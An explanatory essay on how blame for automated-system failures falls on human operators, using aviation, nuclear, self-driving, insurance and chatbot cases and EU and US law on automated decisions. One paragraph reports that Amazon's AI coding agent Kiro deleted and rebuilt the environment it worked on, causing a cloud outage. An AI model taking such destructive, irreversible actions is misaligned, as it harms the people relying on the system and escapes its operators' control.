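In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. This can happen by accident or by design.

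One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, and its other readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had left the operators to guess at something the automatic system could measure.

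Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall. But the plane was at such a steep angle that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

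Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, no certified part has failed, and only the pilot can be blamed. An insurer can put its reviewer in the same position by displaying an instruction on her screen to verify every recommendation. When a wrong refusal goes out, the software has worked as documented, so the error counts as her failure to verify.

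Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer before the story became public.

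Elish's examples are a few famous accidents chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish how often operators take unfair blame. She is writing about public perceptions, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 did make serious mistakes. Her concept is most useful for comparing a person's share of the blame with their share of the control, but it doesn't determine how much blame is fair.

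### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel and was paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

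The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash, towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before it. Phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it.

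In the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had removed the second operator from each car. It rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining one, and it had no effective measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

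Uber had reason to expect trouble. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the fatal collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation.

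Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB's findings did not automatically lead to the prosecution, since the agency does not assign blame and the law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

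Marc Green, a human factors consultant, objects even to the NTSB's choice of probable cause. His *Death By Uber 4* argues that 72 routine trips round the same test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the phrase "automation complacency" puts the fault inside the operator's head. He is right about ordinary wandering attention, which no amount of effort prevents for long. Vasquez's phone use is harder to excuse, because she could have left the phone alone that night. But the NTSB itself called long visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber could have discovered her habit by watching its own recordings. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it was unfair to prosecute her alone for a failure that her employer had made much more likely.

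### Whom managers would blame

Businesses have not agreed on who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. Asked who is responsible when AI makes a serious mistake, about a quarter each named the employee using it, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the supplier, and about as many were unsure.

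The survey is part of an annual study, now in its fourth year, by Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 2026). According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, 48% of the managers said they let AI do work but require a person's approval before it takes effect. Another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the decision to a person, and 17% let it act alone with some monitoring. So about five in six managers have a person approve the work or make the decision, and that person is the easiest to blame. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said the most common answer when he asks senior leaders who would be responsible is that they have never thought about it.

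Workers seem even less certain about who is to blame when an AI agent fails. In a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% whoever had created the agent, according to Startups Magazine. Another 39% said nobody was responsible or that they didn't know.

These surveys record opinions about an unspecified mistake, and someone might reasonably blame the employee for one mistake and the risk team for another. The results are still a warning to staff, because if a company has not decided in advance who is to blame, how it treats a reviewer after a wrongful refusal may depend on which manager handles the complaint.

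Donna Wilczek, a software executive at the invoicing company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On her account, the executive who approved the AI's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers for the decision they are genuinely able to make. This rule is sensible, but it depends almost entirely on what "genuinely able" means, which needs to be defined.

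### Whether holding people to account makes them check

Employers sometimes defend blame as a way to keep staff alert. Managers do seem to check less when they feel that someone else would be responsible for a mistake, though the evidence is weaker than much of the coverage suggests. The evidence comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. According to Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The researchers told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

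Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to the number of errors they found. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts found about 16% fewer errors when the documents were labelled as coming from an AI employee rather than an AI tool, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and eight more to the AI, according to the paper as quoted in Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. About 23% of managers in the wider survey work at such companies. If that share holds for the experiment, this group had fewer than 200 members spread over three labels, and their companies may differ from others in many ways.

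SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that 98% of the managers in the control group asked for a further review of the documents when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. Disagreeing with the software also means extra work for the claims reviewer, since only an override requires a written justification.

Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) suggests that companies could make managers directly responsible for the mistakes of AI subordinates. Wiles and colleagues did not test this, but Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested something close to it in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directions and sometimes failed to report a problem. Students told that they would have to justify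 their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, followed fewer of the wrong directions and missed fewer of the unreported problems. Making students answer for something narrower, such as response speed, did not have this benefit.

Results for professionals are less encouraging. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible, so an employer cannot conclude that telling staff they are accountable would have the same effect.

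According to Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), pressure to explain a decision makes people think more carefully when they know about it before they form an opinion, and when the listener is well informed, has views they don't know, and cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. When they know what the listener wants to hear, they tend to say it.

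The insurer could create the useful kind of pressure cheaply by having an experienced adjuster pick five of the reviewer's files at random each month, including ones she got right, and ask her how she decided them. A reprimand after a complaint has almost none of these features. It comes after the decision, concerns only a bad outcome, and may teach her mainly to avoid decisions that lead to complaints. Neither kind of pressure gives her more time or supplies a missing document.

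### When the employer wants agreement

An employer can also put pressure on staff in the wrong direction, by holding them to account for how closely they follow the system. The best-known allegations concern nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, used it for people with private Medicare plans. In November 2023, STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's projection, and later within 1%.

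One extra day on a 20-day stay is a 5% departure. If the 1% target applied to each patient, a case manager could hardly ever grant that day. If it applied to an average, she would have to offset the day by ending another patient's care sooner. In both cases, she might have formal authority to disagree with the software but a strong reason not to do so.

Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota the same month, in Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. They allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, and that it used the software in place of doctors' judgement. They also allege an error rate of about 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. That is a poor estimate of the overall rate because, by the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the clearest cases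 are probably the most likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that the software helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, partly because the plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so he made no finding about how accurate the software was or whether anyone lost a job for disagreeing with it. If the allegations about staff are true, it would be very unfair to blame a case manager for a stay that ended too soon because she followed the projection.

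In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, which had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

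The "user error" explanation may be accurate. An engineer who gives an agent more access than it needs, against clear instructions, has made a mistake that has nothing to do with the opacity of AI. But the explanation leaves out who controlled the permissions and whether anyone else had to approve the change. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review this kind of access. The company could have introduced that safeguard earlier, but a single engineer could not.

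Entrepreneur reports two similar incidents described by Leeron Walter, a vice-president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. She does not name the companies. At a large retailer, an employee made a mistake in the instructions for an AI system, which in less than six hours wrongly told over 18,000 customers about refunds or cancelled orders. That is at least 50 messages a minute, too many for anyone to read. At an electronics company, a similar mistake listed a leading product at an 85% discount for three hours. It is fair to blame the employees for badly written instructions, but more of the responsibility for the scale of the damage lies with whoever connected the system to every customer, or to the live price list, without a limit or a trial run.

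### What the reviewer can do in a day

Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. If the insurer doubles the reviewer's caseload from sixty files to 120, she has 450 working minutes for them, or

450 / 120 = 3.75 minutes per file

Properly checking a file means reading the policy, opening the plumber's report and comparing the dates, which might take her 15 minutes. At that rate she could check 30 files in a day, but only if she accepted the other 90 without looking at them. Checking all 120 would take 30 hours, or a day's work for four reviewers.

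If the software is wrong about 4% of claims, her queue contains about five mistakes. If she picks the 30 files at random and always recognises a mistake when she checks, she will find a quarter of the mistakes on average, or about one. She will find none on nearly one day in four, even though she worked as hard as she could. She would find all five on about one day in 1,300, or once in six years.

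With 60 files, she would still have checked 30 and found about one mistake, but she would have missed only one instead of nearly four. Her hours limit how many files she can check properly, so every file the insurer adds to a full day goes through unchecked. Telling her to be more careful cannot change this, because more careful checks take longer.

A reviewer can catch more mistakes in the same time if she knows where they are likely to be. Suppose 30 of the 120 files concern very old houses and contain three of the five mistakes. If she knew this, she could check those 30 and catch all three. An insurer that tested its software but withheld the results from her has therefore made her worse at the job, and has weak grounds for blaming her for the mistakes she missed.

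### Five conditions for fair blame

It is fair to blame an operator for following a wrong recommendation only if she had a real chance to recognise the mistake and act on it. That takes five things, which an investigator can look for separately:

| Condition | The reviewer had it if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | she knew what kinds of mistake the software makes | test results and practice claims that the insurer gave her |
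| Time | a proper check fitted into that day's caseload | the length of her queue and the time a full check takes |
| Information | something in the file, or within her reach, pointed to the mistake | what colleagues find in the same file without the recommendation |
| Authority | she could override the software or pass the file on without permission | the software's settings and her written instructions |
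| Freedom from reprisal | colleagues who overrode it or slowed down did not suffer for it | bonuses, warnings and dismissals |

The reviewer needs all five conditions, because the lack of any one can let the mistake through. An hour per file doesn't help if nothing in the file reveals the problem, and a reviewer who spots it may still stay silent if the last person to override the software lost a bonus. When a condition is missing, responsibility for the mistake moves from the reviewer to whoever controlled that condition. For example, the insurer is responsible for the caseload and penalties it sets, and a supplier that hid a known fault is responsible for the reviewer not knowing about it.

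Licensed professionals may owe more than this, because the rules of their profession can require them to refuse a tool they cannot check. Legal protection for overrides varies between workplaces, so an investigator should check both the written policy and what happened to staff who overrode the system in the past.

In Tempe, Vasquez appears to have met most of the conditions for fair blame. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the automated system as a factor. She could see the road, could brake without permission, and would likely have had time to do so. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, and NaviHealth's case managers, if the lawsuit's allegations are true, were not free from reprisal. The test therefore distinguishes between people who might all be described as having failed to step in.

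Hindsight can distort an investigator's judgement of all five. Once the manager knows that a claim was valid, the neighbour's letter on page nine looks like an obvious clue. To correct for this, aviation safety specialists use a substitution test, in which they ask whether someone else with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. The insurer could run one by placing a disguised copy of the file in the queues of ten other reviewers, with the same recommendation and the same caseload. If seven of them also refuse the claim, the reviewer did nothing unusual, and disciplining her would not make the next mistake less likely.

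When a reviewer blames a mistake on a long queue, the insurer can check its records and will sometimes find that the excuse is false. If she had twelve files that afternoon and finished an hour early, she had time. If she had a safe way to report that she could not keep up and never used it, she shares responsibility for the unchecked files. An insurer that keeps no such records cannot disprove the excuse and should not discipline her on a guess.

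A reviewer does not deserve punishment merely because she had everything she needed. People who are well prepared and paying attention still overlook things. If the conditions are met, the insurer may ask whether she was at fault, but it has to look at what she did to decide.

### What stays the operator's fault

Aviation's approach to that second question is called "just culture". Airlines need pilots and engineers to report their own mistakes, because otherwise a hazard can go unnoticed until it kills someone. People do not report mistakes they will be fired for, but an airline that forgave everything would keep reckless pilots. EU Regulation 376/2014 on the reporting of aviation incidents therefore protects staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

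David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American hospitals, divides the middle ground further. He would console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who had drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk. Most over-reliance on AI looks like a slip or a habit. A reviewer who stops opening the plumber's report after accepting 500 correct recommendations in a row has drifted. The first remedy is to show her what she has missed and find out why the habit grew.

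A claims handler remains at fault for some conduct even in a badly run office. The clearest example is falsely recording that she telephoned the plumber. This deceives the claimant and everyone who later relies on the file, and neither a heavy caseload nor an opaque system forced her to invent the call. Ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this file" is different if the software won't release a decision without it. An insurer that requires 120 such ticks from someone who can check only 30 files has designed a process that produces false records, and it should add a box for "not verified".

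A worker is also at fault if she ignores a clear warning about the case in front of her. A general notice at the foot of every screen that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't count, because it gives her nothing to act on. But if the software warns her that "The address on this report does not match the insured property", she can check that in seconds. If she dismisses the warning and refuses the claim, she can hardly use the software's opacity as an excuse. The insurer should still look at how many warnings she gets, because someone who sees 200 false alarms a day will soon stop reading them.

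Using a forbidden tool is closest to what aviation calls a wilful violation. A reviewer who pastes a claimant's medical details into a public chatbot, despite clear instructions not to, exposes the claimant to a risk the insurer tried to prevent. Here too the employer may have contributed. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute report cited by Báo Hà Tĩnh, 29% of professionals said they lacked access to AI tools that meet their professional standards. If managers praise the speed of people who are obviously using banned software, they have in practice permitted it, and it would be arbitrary to punish only the person whose mistake became public.

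Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, argues that who has the power to decide what counts as blameworthy matters more than where they draw the line. Independent bodies such as the NTSB investigate transport accidents, but a wrongful refusal would normally go to the reviewer's own manager. That manager may have set the caseload, chosen the software and praised the reviewer's speed the month before, and has an interest in finding that she was careless. The insurer should appoint an investigator from outside that management chain, let the reviewer see the logs and test results, and have the manager's decisions examined under the same rules as hers.

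## What is owed to customers, patients and applicants

A fair investigation can protect the claims reviewer, but it does little for the homeowner, who may not know that software was involved. After seeing the file, recommendation and score for each of a few hundred claims, the reviewer may notice that the software does badly on old houses. The homeowner cannot tell from a single letter whether other people were refused for the same bad reason.

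Her signature makes this worse, because it suggests somebody read and weighed the plumber's report. If she accepted the recommendation after a glance, nobody judged the claim, yet the letter looks the same as one she spent an hour on. A homeowner may decide not to complain because a person seems to have considered everything already.

The insurer could owe this homeowner notice that it used AI, reasons for the refusal, a review by someone able to change the decision, correction of any mistake, and a search for other people the same mistake harmed. Staff can meet these obligations only if the insurer gives them the means to do so.

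### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the simplest case, software gives a customer false information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and applied within a week of buying the first ticket. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

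Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member thought this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

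The ruling carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024) calls it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools (*Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*). Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that produced its terms might do better.

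The case was also easy because Moffatt could put a screenshot of the chatbot's answer beside the airline's policy. A customer whose claim is refused because of a fraud score of 91 has nothing to compare the score with. But if customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, they shouldn't have to work out whether its claims software was right. The employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal had only one claim to decide, so nobody had to find out how many other bereaved passengers had relied on the same answer.

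### When a score is itself the decision

EU law gives people a stronger right when no human takes a real part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

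The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with another way to avoid the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. If that were right, only the lender would have owed her an explanation, and the lender generally doesn't have the details of the score it would need to give one.

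The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful, whether or not the person objects, unless an exception in Article 22 applies. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A score that lenders often disregard might fall outside the article.

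For the claims insurer, the relevant figure is how often a high fraud score ends in refusal. Suppose 60 of 1,000 claims score above 85 and the reviewers refuse 58 of them. The overall agreement rate could obscure this because it also counts hundreds of routine payments. The score would then have much the same influence as SCHUFA's. This would matter even if the score were usually right, because the court's test concerns influence, not accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, since SCHUFA was a separate company with its own legal responsibility for the data. If the insurer calculates the score itself, a court would more likely ask whether the reviewer played a real part in the refusal.

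The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the amendments to the AI Act. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects on behalf of a digital rights group that automation could become "necessary" merely because a company had designed its service around it. An insurer could then justify automated refusals on the grounds that it had designed its service to use them.

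National governments appear to share some of this concern. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that their first draft would have deleted the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces the final position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists that position's main changes to the GDPR and mentions none to automated decisions. This is consistent with the first draft but does not prove that the final position kept the deletion. Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides agree.

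### Whether it helps to tell people that AI was used

The AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Article 26(11), as published by the European Commission, requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty therefore still applies when a loan officer signs off the decision. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, the date DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for Annex III systems. It will help a loan applicant but not the homeowner, because Annex III leaves out home insurance claims.

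People who favour notice argue that nobody challenges a fault they have no reason to suspect. The speed of his late-night rejection gave Derek Mobley a clue, but most applicants have none. Notices would also help advice centres and regulators, who see many refusals and could spot a pattern that no single claimant could. Sean Callagy, a lawyer who founded an AI company, recommends in IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* that people whose claims fail ask in writing whether an automated system was involved. This is sensible advice, but it helps only people who already wonder whether one was.

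Critics answer that a notice costs the company almost nothing and gives the customer nothing to act on. An insurer could print "We may use AI to help assess your claim" on every letter, and customers would soon stop reading it. Some might not contest a decision because they assume a computer is objective, while others might contest sound decisions and lengthen the queue for everyone else. The insurer could also argue later that the claimant had known about the software.

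These objections are strong against the general sentence but much weaker against a notice in the refusal letter that the software recommended refusal, along with the document it relied on and the phone number of someone who can review the decision. The insurer could test the difference by randomly assigning claimants to receive one version or the other, then comparing how many challenged the refusal and how many of those won.

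To keep this promise, the reviewer needs a record of what the software did before the file reached her, since a fraud score may have sent it to her queue. She also needs permission to answer honestly when a claimant phones and asks. The insurer should say "a member of our team has reviewed your claim" only when that is true. A similar promise helped the contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed.

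### Reasons that a claimant can dispute

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most Annex III systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right's starting date is less certain than that of Article 26(11). Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so it arguably took effect in August 2026. But it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so an organisation could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

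American lenders already have a more specific duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They generally have 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and the notice must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule makes no exception for models that nobody can explain, so a lender that cannot get the real reasons from its model has to find them elsewhere or stop using the model to refuse people.

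The CJEU took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. It thought a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

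An explanation of what would have changed the result is useful because it shows people which fact to dispute. Ji notes that some researchers in this area also consider whether people could realistically make the change. Telling a homeowner that the claim would have succeeded if the house were newer does not help. If the insurer instead explains that it thought the leak had lasted for weeks, the homeowner can send a photograph of the dry floor from the day before.

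Reasons can also be false without anyone intending to lie. A reviewer who accepts the software's recommendation to refuse a claim, and then has to explain the refusal, may find a plausible policy clause that played no part in the recommendation or her own decision. The insurer can reduce this risk by letting her refuse a claim only if she can name the clause and the document that proves it applies, and would refuse on that evidence alone. Otherwise, the insurer should pay or investigate further. She therefore needs the policy wording, the documents and time to read them, and nobody should count a missing reason against her. DLA Piper gives the example of a claims tool that an integrator has built on another company's model, where contracts have to settle who can explain the model.

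### Whether a second reviewer gives a real review

Some American law requires human judgement from the start. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's records and the treating doctor's recommendation. But the act sets no minimum time for this review, so a reviewer could still approve the software's recommendations in bulk.

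Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. For important decisions, such as those on credit, insurance and jobs, it would entitle people to reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and its content has remained in dispute. They may have changed the law again, so anyone relying on the 2024 text would need to check for amendments.

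An appeal usually goes to a second reviewer, who may see the same recommendation as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the software's wrong refusals. If the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only a quarter of the wrong refusals would get past both. But a misleading citation that persuaded one reviewer may well persuade another. If the second reviewer misses 90% of the wrong refusals that the first missed, the appeal only reduces the share that get through from 50% to 45%.

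Defenders of the ordinary appeal reply that the second reviewer has a different task from the first. The claimant can send new evidence, the reviewer can spend an hour on the file, and mistakes are probably more common among disputed refusals than among claims in general. Hiding the software's output also hides anything useful it found, such as a page the first reviewer overlooked.

None of this requires the reviewer to see the recommendation first. She could reach a provisional decision from the evidence, then read the recommendation and her colleague's reasons, and explain any change of mind. With ordinary claims, judging first may cause more mistakes than it prevents, because so few recommendations are wrong. But suppose that 20% of contested refusals are wrong, and that judging first improves accuracy on them by 16 percentage points, as it did with misleading advice in Yan's experiment.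 Per 1,000 appeals, it would produce about 32 more correct decisions on the 200 wrongful refusals. If it reduced accuracy by one point on the other 800, it would cause eight more mistakes. The percentages come from classrooms, so the insurer should check them on its own appeals, but on these figures the case for judging first is much stronger for appeals than for routine claims.

The second reviewer must also be able to pay the claim without approval from the manager who set the refusal targets. Otherwise that manager could block the payment even when the reviewer thinks the homeowner is owed it.

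### From one error to a search of past decisions

When a review finds a mistake, reversing the decision may not be enough. A wrongful suspicion of fraud may also have raised the homeowner's premium or reached other insurers, so the person who corrects it needs a list of everywhere the decision went and the authority to change those records. Ji argues for "counterfactual reparation", acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-assisted decision closed off. Ji has life-changing choices in mind, but the idea also suits a family that borrowed at high interest to replace its kitchen, because paying the original claim a year late does not cover that interest.

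The same mistake may have harmed people who never complained. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined about 22,000 fraud findings that its computer system had made between 2013 and 2015, and reversed 93% of them. By then the state had taken wages and tax refunds from many of the people involved.

Suppose the insurer installs a new version of its software on 5 January. On 5 October, a second reviewer upholds an appeal over a pipe that burst overnight. The plumber had noted "old corrosion on the joint", and the software had recommended refusing the claim under the exclusion for slow leaks. But corrosion can explain why a pipe burst without showing that it had leaked for weeks.

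The insurer pays the homeowner and, the same day, switches off recommendations to refuse water damage claims. Its analysts then run the file through the stored version again, with and without the plumber's phrase. Without it, the model recommends paying the claim instead of refusing it. They repeat the test on 20 similar files, and the recommendation changes in 17. They still can't explain how the model works, but they now know to search for that phrase in other claims.

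Since January the insurer has refused 1,800 water damage claims, and the plumber mentioned corrosion in 400 of them. Experienced staff decide all 400 again without seeing the recommendation. At 15 minutes a file and £30 an hour, this takes 100 hours and costs £3,000. They find that 90 claims, worth an average of £3,000 each, were wrongly refused, so the insurer owes £270,000.

A search for one word can miss related mistakes, so staff also re-examine a random 300 of the other 1,400 refusals. They find three more that were wrong, which suggests about 14 among the 1,400, although the true number could plausibly be between three and 40. In two of the three, the plumber had written "rusted", so the insurer searches again for "rust" and similar words. It also looks for homeowners who withdrew their claims after hearing that a refusal was likely, because their claims are not among the refusals.

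An insurer has a financial reason not to search, since £3,000 of work has uncovered £270,000 that almost nobody was asking for. But it owed this money under its contracts before it searched. It should commit to such searches before it knows what they will cost, and its regulator should be able to ask for the results.

The search also depends on records. If the insurer had deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost those for January to early April. It could still read the old claim files, but could no longer establish what the software had recommended. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, which is a fair reason not to store everything indefinitely. In England people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, so the insurer has good reason to keep records of refusals that long and delete routine data on small payments sooner.

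The 90 homeowners should not have to apply again. The insurer sends each of them the money with interest, a plain account of the mistake, and an invitation to claim for further losses such as the cost of a loan. It tells its reviewers what went wrong so that they can recognise the same mistake in new files. It also gives the supplier the 17 test cases so that other insurers using the same version can find their own wrongful refusals.
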